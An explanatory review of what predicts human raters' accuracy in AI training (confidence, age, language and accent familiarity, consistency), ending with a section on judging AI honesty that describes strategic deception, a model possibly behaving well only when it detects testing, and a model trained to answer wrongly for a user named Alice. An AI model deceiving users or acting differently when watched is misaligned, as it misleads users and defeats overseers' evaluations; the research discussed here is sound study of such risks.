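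Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains why people tend to be more confident in answers that most others also choose. When people answer a question, they bring to mind a few considerations, choose the answer that most of these support, and feel confident if nearly all of them agree. Because people draw on much the same considerations, the most common answer is also the one each person can choose with little inner conflict.

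As a simplified example, suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour answer A, and that each person thinks of three and goes with the majority. About 78% of people will choose A. Of those, 44% will have all three considerations supporting their answer, compared with 13% of the people who choose B. The A group will therefore feel more confident, whether or not A is true.

All 16 experiments that Koriat brought together in the 2018 paper showed the same reversal. Their subjects included geography, line lengths, memory for sentences and guesses about other people's preferences. One geography question was whether Toronto or Venice is further north. Venice is, but someone who thinks of Canadian winters and Italian summers could easily feel sure that Toronto is.

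Unfair line-ups may produce errors in a similar way. Wixted and Wells found that high-confidence identifications became much less reliable when the innocent suspect looked the most like the culprit of anyone in the line-up. This resemblance would lead many witnesses to pick the same wrong person and feel sure about it.

The pattern also appears in reasoning, which is closer to checking an AI's answer. In *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning*, participants evaluated short logical arguments in one experiment and drew their own conclusions in another. Confidence was a good indicator of accuracy on problems that most people got right, but a poor one on problems that most got wrong. Overall, its correlation with accuracy was low.

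### Asking raters how sure they are

These results make low confidence more useful to a developer than high confidence. If a rater is unsure whether a chatbot's code is correct, the developer has a good reason to run it or ask someone else. But a rater who feels certain may either know the answer or have been convinced by a mistake that would convince everyone else too.

AI training could make convincing mistakes more common. RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, so errors that most people notice should gradually disappear, and many of the remaining errors will be ones most people miss. Koriat's results suggest that raters who miss these errors will be more confident than the few who catch them. Confidence would then become a less reliable sign of accuracy as models improved. This is a prediction, since nobody in these experiments rated AI answers.

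Confidence may also add less than it seems to when several people rate each answer. If it mainly follows the popular view, the vote already contains much of the same information. Confidence would be more useful when only one person rates each answer, as an easily collected hint of whether others would agree. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) found that following the more confident member of a pair beat even the better member on questions that most people got right, but backfired where the majority was wrong. Weighting ratings by confidence could carry the same risk.

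Before relying on confidence ratings, a developer could use gold items to measure how often each rater is right at each level of confidence. The result would depend largely on the choice of items. When Koriat randomly selected questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people, participants got nearly 80% right. Few questions in such a set mislead the majority, so confidence looks trustworthy. The developer would need to add wrong answers that sound right to most people, such as a fluent proof with a false step.

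Outside such a test, it is hard to know which answers are misleading. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, responding to Koriat's work in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues could identify in advance the problems that the crowd gets wrong. With such cues, a developer could follow the most confident rater on ordinary answers and the least confident on misleading ones.

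## Age, education and other personal traits

A developer can learn a rater's age and education from an application form, before the rater judges anything. Aamodt and Custer's meta-analysis found no significant link between accuracy in detecting lies and age, education or gender. But its age result is weak evidence about older people because, according to *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* (2019), most lie-detection research uses college students. Experiments that compare young adults with much older ones are more informative.

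### Age and lie detection

Several experiments found that older adults were worse than younger adults at telling lies from truths. In *Challenges older adults face in detecting deceit*, Stanley and Blanchard-Fields (2008) showed 364 people 20 interviews about a crime or an opinion, and the older adults were less accurate. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Age-Related Differences in Deception* reports that Ruffman and colleagues got the same result in 2012, when 30 people aged 17 to 26 and 30 aged 60 to 89 judged whether speakers were giving their real opinions.

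Sweeney and Ceci (2014), in *Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex*, used more natural lies. They filmed people who thought they were helping a trainee research assistant practise an interview. The assistant deliberately made three mistakes when repeating back their answers. A supervisor then asked them whether the assistant had made more than two, and said the assistant's job depended on the answer. Some people lied to protect the assistant. When 84 students and 77 people aged 60 to 93 judged 24 of these clips, the students were right 66% of the time and the older adults 58%.

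Three newer experiments didn't find this deficit. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, showed 119 people real televised pleas for help finding a missing relative. Half of the speakers were later convicted of murdering that relative. The older adults had a d′ of 0.60 and the younger ones 0.40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hughes, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable brain activity for high-stakes deception detection in young and older adults*, used shorter versions of such pleas with 103 people in a brain scanner. The older adults did significantly better, but neither group's accuracy was reliably different from chance. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), 221 younger and 109 older adults judged whether people were describing a picture truthfully, and both groups scored around chance. That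 experiment was large enough that it would very probably have revealed a gap as wide as Sweeney and Ceci's.

Older adults may differ from younger adults more reliably in truth bias. In *Younger and Older Adults’ Lie-Detection and Credibility Judgments of Children’s Coached Reports* (O'Connor, Lyon and Evans, 2019), 100 younger and 100 older adults watched children who either told the truth or hid a misdeed with a coached story. The older adults were worse at telling lies from the truth, believed the children more often and felt more confident.

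In Gunderson and ten Brinke's experiment, the older adults also had the stronger truth bias. A rater with their average d′ and c would catch about 44% of the lies and wrongly doubt 23% of the truths, compared with 53% and 37% for a rater with the younger group's averages. If a developer counted only the lies caught, the younger raters would look better, although the older ones would be right slightly more often overall.

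Sweeney and Ceci reported no age difference in bias, but their formula may have hidden one. They define bias as z(F) − d′/2, with negative values meaning truth bias, whereas the standard measure with that sign is z(F) + d′/2. The printed version makes people who discriminate well look more trusting than they are. If Sweeney and Ceci used it, the usual criterion c, where higher values mean more truth bias, is about 0.31 for the students and 0.70 for the older adults. The printed formula fits the two groups' accuracy better than the standard one would, which suggests they did use it, so the older adults were probably more trusting here too.

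| Experiment | Older adults' discrimination (d′) | Older adults' truth bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney and Ceci | Lower (0.56 against 1.05) | No difference as published; stronger if recalculated (0.70 against 0.31) |
| O'Connor and colleagues | Lower | Stronger |
| Gunderson and ten Brinke | No clear difference (0.60 against 0.40) | Stronger (0.44 against 0.12) |
| Hughes and colleagues | Higher (0.23 against −0.22) | No difference (0.03 against −0.03) |

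Age doesn't seem to have a fixed effect on how well raters tell lies from truths. Results may differ between studies partly because the videos showed different speakers. For example, Sweeney and Ceci's raters found older men the hardest to judge, while Ruffman and colleagues' raters found older speakers easier than younger ones. The experiments also compare different generations at one point in time, so they can't show whether anyone's judgment changed with age.

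Why older adults sometimes do worse matters for AI rating. Ruffman and colleagues attributed the gap to older adults' poorer recognition of emotions in faces. Stanley and Blanchard-Fields found a link with emotion recognition only when older adults watched the crime interviews without sound. Sweeney and Ceci's results fit this explanation less well, because the students' lead was 14 points with sound and picture, 7 with sound alone and 1 with the picture alone. However, neither group did much better than chance on the silent clips, which left little room for a gap. Sweeney and Ceci suggest weaker hearing and vision as another possible cause.

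Both explanations involve seeing and hearing the speaker, so they give little reason to expect an age gap among people who rate written answers. The stronger truth bias could more easily carry over to text if it reflects a general willingness to trust, but these experiments all used recordings and did not test that.

The older adults in Sweeney and Ceci's experiment were worse at detecting lies than the students, even though they had more education (about 17 years on average, compared with 13). This is weak evidence about the effect of education, since the two groups also differed in age by half a century. Sweeney and Ceci had expected women to detect lies better than men, but found no difference.

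### Recognising AI-made images and sound

Age also predicted how well people recognised AI-made media in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, first posted in March 2024 and published in 2025). In online surveys designed to resemble a news feed, 1,276 people classified images, audio clips, silent videos and videos with sound as real or synthetic. Average accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. Participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those containing synthetic material, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.09 and a clear bias towards answering "real".

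Older participants were less accurate with every type of media, and the decline was steepest for audio and for videos with sound. Younger people did best on videos with sound, while older people did worst on them. Cooke and colleagues suspect hearing loss is the cause, partly because people are less likely to treat it than poor eyesight. But they didn't test participants' hearing, and they added the age analysis after seeing the data.

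An experiment with human voices also supports the idea that age affects how well people hear differences between voices. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, Vyshnevetska, Giroud and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people aged 19 to 35 and 32 people aged 65 to 83 whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. The younger listeners were better at telling speakers apart (they had a higher d′), and the older ones had no advantage with voices of their own age. The experiment doesn't show that younger people are better at judging whether a speaker, human or artificial, is honest.

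Self-reported knowledge of synthetic media made no difference in Cooke and colleagues' study. People who said they were highly familiar with it scored 51.9%, and those who said they were unfamiliar scored 51.1%. Participants may have misjudged how much they knew, or the clips may have contained too few cues for knowledge to help. Self-reported knowledge would therefore have been of little use to a developer choosing raters for this task.

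### Why a real difference can be useless for hiring

Age explained about 4% of the variance in Cooke and colleagues' accuracy scores, a correlation of about −.2. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with 1,276 participants, even a correlation of .06 would have been statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a trait is useful for choosing raters.

If age and accuracy are normally distributed with a correlation of −.2, a developer who knows only the ages of two applicants and picks the younger will get the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. If the developer hires the younger half of a large pool, about 44% of those hired will score below the pool's median accuracy, and about 44% of those turned away would have scored above it.

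Hiring only the younger half would also raise average accuracy only slightly. Participants made about 97 judgments each, so chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation was 7 points, the gain would be about 1 point, from roughly 51% to 52%.

The difference is larger between people at opposite ends of the age range. If ages had a standard deviation of 15 years and accuracy fell steadily with age, a typical 20-year-old would score nearly 5 points higher than a typical 70-year-old. But a randomly chosen 70-year-old would still outscore a randomly chosen 20-year-old almost a third of the time.

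The 4% figure understates how closely age tracks lasting ability, because part of the other 96% is luck. With the same assumed standard deviation of 7 points, luck would produce about half of the variance, and age would explain only about 8% of the rest.

Sweeney and Ceci found a larger age gap, big enough to matter for a theory of ageing, but their groups also overlap too much for age to identify the better rater. The students' average d′ was about 0.45 standard deviations higher than the older adults', so a random student would outscore a random older adult about 62% of the time.

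### Predicting inconsistent ratings

Fewer researchers have looked for traits that predict the quality of the ratings used in RLHF. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied inconsistency, or how unstable a person's ratings are. They used the PluriHarms dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and the PRISM dataset, in which people rated AI answers.

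Some raters gave very different scores to similar items. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three standard chatbot greetings, each a reply to "Hello". A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave zero to nearly the same request in different words.

To see whether personal traits could predict inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

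inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally many of that rater's scores, chosen at random)

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for prompts on the same theme were no more alike than their scores for random prompts. A lower ratio means scores within a theme were more alike.

The researchers then tried to predict this ratio for 97 PluriHarms raters from their age, education, income, sex, race, sexual orientation, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. The estimated effect of age was zero to three decimal places. The largest effect was for sex, with women's ratios 0.044 higher, compared with a typical ratio of about 0.9. The researchers reached the same conclusion with PRISM, and the few effects that reached significance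 in some versions of the analysis were too small to use for screening.

Raters accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the PluriHarms model, while the themes accounted for about half. As in lie detection, this leaves little for any personal trait to predict.

The study isn't precise enough to rule out every useful predictor. The estimated sex difference is tiny compared with the ratio itself, but it is about half the standard deviation between raters, which was only about 0.09. With a larger sample, the effect might hold up or disappear, but sex would be a poor basis for hiring in either case.

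### Consistent raters can be wrong

A less consistent rater can be more accurate. Suppose two people check the same 100 factual claims twice. The first is right 80% of the time, but her mistakes on the two passes are independent, so she gives different verdicts on about 32 claims. The second never changes a verdict but makes the same 40 mistakes both times, so he is right only 60% of the time.

When a rater calls the same claim true once and false once, one of those judgments must be wrong. The first rater did this 32 times, so at least 16% of their judgments were wrong. A rater who never does this could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

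Ghafouri and colleagues' ratio is a less direct measure of accuracy because it compares different prompts. A privacy theme might include both a request for a company's public phone number and a request for help stalking someone. A rater who scores the first 5 and the second 95 is making a sensible distinction, but would look less consistent than someone who scores both 50, because the scores vary more within the theme.

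Selecting consistent raters can also change the verdicts. In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters, whom they describe as more permissive, would flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the dataset has no independent right answers, so we can't tell from it whether the stricter verdicts are better.

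### Separating values from accuracy

Some traits may change what people value without affecting how accurately they judge. For example, a religious rater and a secular one might disagree about whether a chatbot's joke is offensive without either being wrong.

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could apply their meaning consistently, so repeating the items wouldn't reveal the problem. If younger and older raters read "helpful" differently, an apparent age difference in judgment might disappear once the instructions defined the word.

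The older adults in O'Connor and colleagues' experiment found the children more likeable, which is a difference in taste. They were also worse at telling which children were lying, which is a difference in accuracy because the researchers knew who had told the truth.

Truth bias is harder to classify because the right threshold for calling someone a liar depends partly on how bad it is to accuse an honest person or believe a dishonest one. Hughes and colleagues suggest that younger and older people may see the consequences of a false accusation differently. A developer who wants raters to flag every doubtful answer can tell them so.

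These differences matter when a developer uses the same raters for several tasks. Younger listeners might be slightly better at spotting a synthetic voice, but that does not justify letting only younger people judge which answers are respectful. Excluding older raters would remove their views from the training data, and a voice recognition test would not detect that loss.

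## Familiarity with the language and accent

Raters may have to read an AI's answers in a language they learned at school, or listen to a synthetic voice with an unfamiliar accent. Familiarity with the language seems a more promising predictor of accuracy than age or education, because someone who can't follow a statement can't notice that it contradicts itself. The effect seems to depend on the task. Listeners who know a language tend to be better at comparing voices in it, but there is only weak evidence that raters who know a language are better at detecting lies in it.

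### Lies in a language the rater doesn't speak

The most extreme test removes comprehension altogether. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, had Australian psychology students judge 12 recordings of people speaking German, and excluded the three who understood it fluently. The speakers discussed everyday topics such as music, controversial ones such as abortion, or their own misbehaviour.

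Law and colleagues thought that differences between raters might become clearer if the raters couldn't understand the words. Earlier research had found that people with aphasia, which impairs language, detected lies better than other people, so words may distract untrained raters from more useful cues. If so, raters who are good at recognizing emotion by ear or by eye should be noticeably more accurate than other raters when nobody can understand the speaker.

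The 123 students were right 45.4% of the time, significantly worse than guessing. Their scores had a reliability of .15, which isn't clearly different from zero for such a short test. Law and colleagues also measured the students' intelligence, personality, hearing skills and recognition of emotions. None predicted accuracy once they corrected for the number of traits tested. The clearest hint of a link was that students who were better at one test of reading faces were slightly worse at detecting lies.

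As a control, 117 native German speakers judged 18 recordings in German. Their average accuracy was 55.7%, and the reliability of .03 implies a true spread in ability of less than 2 percentage points, similar to estimates from other lie-detection research. Raters therefore differed little in ability, whether or not they understood the language.

The 10-point gap between the two averages is weak evidence that understanding German helped, because only three recordings appeared in both tests and recordings varied widely in difficulty. Among the Germans, the share of raters who were right about a given recording ranged from 18% to 90%. If the recordings were random samples from a larger collection, the gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the choice of recordings could easily have produced it. The Germans were also about nine years older on average.

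### Speakers who use a second language

The psychologist Amy-May Leach has studied a more common situation, in which the rater understands a speaker who is using a second language. In *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers*, Da Silva and Leach (2013) filmed 30 native and second-language English speakers lying or telling the truth about a transgression. The 51 students who watched were more inclined to believe the native speakers. They also felt more confident about truthful native speakers than about truthful second-language speakers.

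Later studies mostly found a similar bias. *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers* (2022) reviewed 11 studies, and in most of them observers tended to judge native speakers as truthful and non-native speakers as lying. One explanation is that people find a statement less believable when they have to work harder to understand it. Another is that second-language speakers often hesitate, repeat themselves and look nervous, which many people take as signs of lying.

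The effect on how well raters tell lies from truths is less consistent. In a thesis, Elizabeth Solodukhin had 132 raters judge 56 speakers at four levels of English, and the raters were least accurate when the speakers were beginners. Evans and colleagues found the opposite in a 2017 experiment, according to a summary from Palo Alto University. Their raters did best with the least proficient speakers because they caught more lies, but they also showed a smaller truth bias toward these speakers, so some of the improvement may reflect greater suspicion.

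*Investigating deception in second language speakers* (Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues, 2018), which Leach co-wrote, suggests that the effect depends on hearing the accent. The researchers staged border-control interviews in English, in which people either gave their real identity or pretended to be someone else. They had 128 native English speakers judge 12 interviews each, half of them deceptive. Each rater judged only native speakers or only second-language speakers, from either the full video, the audio alone, the silent video or a transcript.

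| What raters saw or heard | d′ for native speakers | d′ for second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Sound only | 0.21 | −0.56 |
| Silent video and transcript, averaged | About 0.2 | About 0.1 |

The last row follows from the study's overall averages. Language made no significant difference when raters watched silent video or read a transcript. When they could hear an accent, they tended to find honest second-language speakers more suspicious than lying ones. This is surprising because the second-language speakers who lied had reported more difficulty explaining their answers than those who told the truth, which should have given raters a useful cue. The study had only 24 second-language speakers, so the result may partly reflect the particular people in the sample.

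Akehurst and colleagues also report a truth bias for native speakers and none for second-language speakers, but their measure of bias, β, makes this hard to interpret. It is related to the criterion c, the rater's threshold for calling something a lie, by

β = e^(c × d′)

If d′ is zero, β is 1 (no bias) wherever the rater sets the threshold. A rater with a constant truth bias of c = 0.3 would have a β of about 1.06 when d′ is 0.21, but when d′ is −0.20, β would be only 0.94, which looks like a lie bias. The difference Akehurst and colleagues found (1.24 against 1.06) could therefore come partly from poorer discrimination. The share of "truthful" verdicts would be a safer measure of bias here.

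The transcript results are the most relevant to people rating written AI answers. A written answer has no accent, so the largest effect in the experiment wouldn't arise. It could arise with a voice assistant if raters trusted a familiar accent more than a foreign one.

### The rater's own command of the language

A developer choosing raters needs to know how the rater's language skills affect accuracy more than how the speaker's do. Leach, Snellings and Gazaille (2017) tested the effect of raters' skills in *Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non-native Speakers' Deception*. They showed 284 native and non-native English speakers videos of people who lied or told the truth about cheating on a test. Raters judged native speakers more accurately than non-native speakers, but the raters' own proficiency in English had no effect on how well they could tell lies from truths.

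Proficiency affected raters' bias, but two accounts differ on the direction. According to the published abstract, more proficient raters were more likely to believe the speakers. *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, a thesis that seems to describe the same 284 raters, reports that less proficient raters were more likely to believe them. The published result fits the idea that statements seem truer when they are easier to understand, but that isn't enough to show which account is right. In both accounts, proficiency didn't help raters tell lies from truths.

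This is only limited evidence that second-language raters would judge AI answers as well as native speakers. Even native speakers detect lies so poorly that a language barrier can't lower accuracy much. It could lower accuracy much more in a task that native speakers do well.

### Comparing voices

Comparing voices is one such task, at least when recordings are clear. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) asked whether a court judge could identify a speaker by ear as accurately as an automatic system. Their listeners, who all had degrees, heard 61 pairs of recordings of Australian men. In 31 of the pairs, both recordings were of the same man. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds and was made poor in quality to match a real case. One recording in each pair imitated a telephone call with people talking in the background, and the other imitated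 an interview in an echoing room.

The listeners were 53 Australians, 61 North Americans who knew the language but were less familiar with the accent, and 55 Spanish speakers who all knew at least some English. They gave a likelihood ratio for each pair of recordings. An answer of 10 in favour of "same speaker" meant they judged what they heard to be ten times as likely if one man had made both recordings than if two men had.

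Basu and colleagues scored these answers with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

C = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/s) + average of log₂(1 + d)]

Here s and d are the likelihood ratios in favour of "same speaker", with s used for pairs that had the same speaker and d for pairs that had different speakers. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 1, meaning the recordings favour neither conclusion, provides no useful information and scores exactly 1. The penalty for an answer of 100 is only 0.01 if the speakers are the same, but 6.7 if they are different.

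| Listeners | Number | Scored 1 or worse | Leaned towards "different speakers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 | 48 |
| North American | 61 | 33 | 57 |
| Spanish-language | 55 | 41 | 50 |

Just over half of the English-language listeners and three-quarters of the Spanish-language ones therefore did no better than someone who always answered 1. If language made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time. Familiarity with the accent mattered less. The two English-speaking groups had similar shares of listeners scoring 1 or worse, although the Australians' median was somewhat better and nine of them beat the best North American. In an earlier experiment that Basu and colleagues describe, British listeners' familiarity with a southern British accent was unrelated to how often they confused speakers.

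The automatic system scored 0.42 and the best listener scored 0.51, where lower is better. The system also classified 87% of the pairs correctly, more than any listener.

### Poor hearing or too much confidence?

A listener who can tell the speakers apart can still score 1 or worse. One listener almost always answered 100, in favour of one conclusion or the other, and scored 2.29. Another always answered 2 and scored 0.93. The formula implies that both were right about 66% of the time. The first did worse by expressing far more certainty than that accuracy justified.

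A reviewer of the study suggested correcting the listeners' answers for this before comparing them with the system, which had already been corrected in this way. Basu and colleagues replied that the raw answers mattered because nobody corrects a court judge's answers. A developer, however, could use gold items to make the correction. The scores also can't be used to tell how much of the Spanish-language listeners' disadvantage came from hearing fewer differences between voices and how much from misjudging their own certainty.

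The bias towards "different speakers" was similar in all three groups. More than 90% of the listeners gave lower likelihood ratios, on average, than the system. Basu and colleagues first suspected that the mismatched recordings caused this by making one man sound like two. But the second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found a substantial bias in the same direction even with high-quality recordings, and also when listeners were warned about the mismatch. Language affected how useful the listeners' answers were but hardly changed their bias. In lie detection, Leach and colleagues found the reverse for raters' language proficiency.

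Listeners were also poor judges of their own skill. Before and after the test, they rated how well they could identify speakers in general and Australian men in particular. They received no feedback in between.

| Listeners | Speakers in general: lower afterwards | Speakers in general: higher afterwards | Australian men: lower afterwards | Australian men: higher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
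| Australian (53) | 26 | 2 | 29 | 2 |
| North American (61) | 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 |
| Spanish-language (55) | 19 | 2 | 23 | 6 |

Just trying the task led many people to rate their own ability lower. The North American and Spanish-language listeners were more likely to lower their rating for Australian men than for speakers in general, perhaps because they blamed the unfamiliar accent or language for some of the difficulty.

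Before starting, listeners also guessed what percentage of pairs they would get right. Most Australians guessed too high, some by a long way, while the other groups included some people who were far too confident and others who were far too modest. Familiarity may therefore make people overrate themselves. Some of the overconfidence was understandable, since nobody had told listeners how bad the recordings would be. One person in a related version of the test predicted 80% and got 72%, but complained afterwards that they would have predicted 15% or less if they had known about the recordings.

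### Recognising synthetic speech

In *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021) studied expertise, confidence, age and familiarity with the accent in a single experiment. They asked listeners to imagine that they worked for a bank and had to decide whether voices were human or synthetic. The genuine voices and those from three speech generators came in four conditions: clean, over a poor mobile connection, over a faulty internet call and in a noisy restaurant. Each listener heard 32 clips, with English and Scottish accents.

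The 165 listeners included in the analysis were right 56% of the time. They judged clean clips to be human about 20% of the time when the clips came from the two weaker generators, and about 80% of the time when they came from the best generator or from real people. Background noise made the weaker generators much more convincing.

| Characteristic | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
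| Familiarity with the accent | Listeners who grew up in the UK were 1.35 times more likely to be correct | Yes |
| Age | People under 35 did best on internet calls and worst on mobile calls; people over 50 did best on mobile calls | Yes |
| Expertise | Linguists were slightly more accurate | No |
| Confidence | People who were certain that nothing had fooled them seemed the least accurate | No |

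The British advantage may be smaller than it sounds. If the 1.35 reported by Terblanche and colleagues is an odds ratio, which is what their statistical model normally gives, it would correspond to about 61% correct against 54%. *As Good as a Coin Toss* found an even smaller benefit of familiarity, with people classifying AI-made and authentic media correctly 54.5% of the time when they knew the language in the clip and 51.3% when they didn't.

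Suspicion could also explain some of the results, as in the studies of mostly machine-written news, because three-quarters of the clips were synthetic. British listeners may have heard flaws in familiar accents that others missed, or they may just have doubted more of the voices.

The same objection applies to the age results. Listeners of every age judged voices, including real ones, to be less human on internet calls, and they also scored best in that condition. Younger listeners may have been particularly suspicious of internet calls without being better at recognising synthetic speech. Terblanche and colleagues suggest instead that younger people are more used to how such calls sound, though listeners who spent more time on them were not significantly more accurate.

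The speech generators date from 2019, and the best of them already sounded as human as the real speakers, so a modest advantage from knowing the accent may not hold for current systems. The experiment also gives little reason to choose linguists or confident people as raters, although it can't rule out a small benefit from linguistic training.

### Knowing the country

A rater can understand the language of an answer without knowing the place it describes. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) tested whether South Africans were better than other people at spotting false news about their country. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write false versions of ten real English-language articles. 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

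Schlippe and colleagues measured how far each rating was from the ideal, which is 5 for a true article and 1 for a false one. By this measure, South Africans did better on the true articles and worse on the false ones. Converting the distances back into average ratings gives a simpler picture:

| Raters | Average rating of true articles | Average rating of false articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
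| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

South Africans gave higher ratings to both kinds of article, so the two groups mainly differed in how much they trusted the news. On average, both found the false articles slightly more believable than the true ones. The difference was smaller among South Africans (0.08 points compared with 0.27), so local knowledge may have helped a little. But the study reports no significance tests, and ten pairs of articles are a small sample.

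The false versions were also hard to recognise from general knowledge because they kept much of the original. In one, the model kept a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials but added unnamed insiders who attributed them to a personal grudge. A South African who followed the news might accept the article because they already knew about the accusations. Such partial knowledge could also lead a rater to trust an AI answer that gets most facts right but invents one.

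The reasons participants gave are consistent with this. South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic as often when they were wrong as when they were right. People from other countries relied more on the quality of the writing, which they cited more often when they were wrong. But nationality is only a rough guide to familiarity. About 14% of the South Africans said they never read news about South Africa, and 15% of the others read it at least weekly.

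### Reading AI answers in a second language

None of these experiments measured how accurately people judge AI answers written in their second language. The experiment by Leach and colleagues comes closest, but its raters watched videos and could judge by a speaker's manner without following every word. Checking a medical or legal answer is more demanding, because a rater who misses the difference between "unless" and "if" could approve advice that is the opposite of what the patient needs.

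The loss of accuracy would depend partly on what raters do when they don't understand an answer. Suppose a native speaker correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A second-language rater is just as knowledgeable but fails to understand the crucial sentence in one answer out of five. The table shows three ways this rater might handle those answers.

| When the rater doesn't understand | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average |
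|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Approves the answer | 92% | 72% | 82% |
| Rejects the answer | 72% | 92% | 82% |

The average is the same in each case, but the errors have different effects. If raters approve what they don't understand, RLHF could reward mistakes written in difficult language. If they reject it, training could push the model towards simpler wording, even where the subject needs precise terms. The disagreement between the two accounts of Leach and colleagues' experiment matters because it leaves open which of these errors to expect. If raters could mark an answer "I don't understand this", the developer could at least send it to someone else.

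Asking raters whether they are fluent is unlikely to be enough, as with the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. Many listeners in Basu and colleagues' study misjudged how well they would do, even in their own language. A rater may also be fluent in conversation but struggle with a contract, so a useful check would use the kind of text the rater will judge.

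## Judging whether an AI system is honest

A rater can understand an answer, check its facts and still not know whether the AI system was honest. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg and a chatbot says 20 mg. The chatbot may have learned the wrong dose, or it may have learned the right one and given the user another. The patient is in the same danger either way, but the developer has a different problem to fix. Better data might correct the first problem but wouldn't help with the second, because the system already has the right answer.

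### What counts as an AI lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, in which a model lies if it makes a false statement that it believes is false. "Belief" here means something the system represents as true and relies on elsewhere, and doesn't imply that the system is conscious. The table applies the idea to the drug dose.

| Dose the system represents as right | Dose it gives | Correct? | Honest? |
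|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | No | Yes (an honest mistake) |
| 10 mg | 20 mg | No | No (a lie) |
| 20 mg | 10 mg | Yes, by accident | No |

Cooney and colleagues' definition leaves out the accidentally correct answer because the statement is true. But a system that gives the correct dose of 10 mg while representing 20 mg as right is no more honest than one that gives 20 mg while representing 10 mg as right. A rater who only checked the facts would wrongly judge the mistaken system dishonest and the accidentally correct one honest.

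In everyday usage, deception typically also requires an intention to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that developers can measure and reduce a habit such as flattery by watching how a model behaves, but that a strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

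### Why ground truth is hard to obtain

In a lie-detection experiment, the researchers usually know who lied because they asked people to lie. They can't tell as easily whether a model lied, even if they asked it to. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe several ways a researcher could mislabel a model's answer.

A model might give a false answer by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. For example, researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may not intend to deceive her. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the listener is likely to believe.

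The model might also treat the situation as fiction. One widely used honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added stage directions about its posture and expression. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They doubt that role-played denials like this are good examples of deception, because an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts role-played falsehoods as lies anyway, because users see the same incorrect content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Whether a rater has judged such an answer correctly can therefore depend on which standard is used.

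A prompt can change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, in which case Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

Comparing a model's answer with its knowledge can also lead to a wrong judgment about honesty. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and added that the right answer would help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was making "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". An automatic check of only the letter would count this as a lie, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

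Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe this, or it might learn the phrase without representing anything as true or false. The team surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Earlier tests of lie detectors may therefore have used unreliable labels of which statements were lies.

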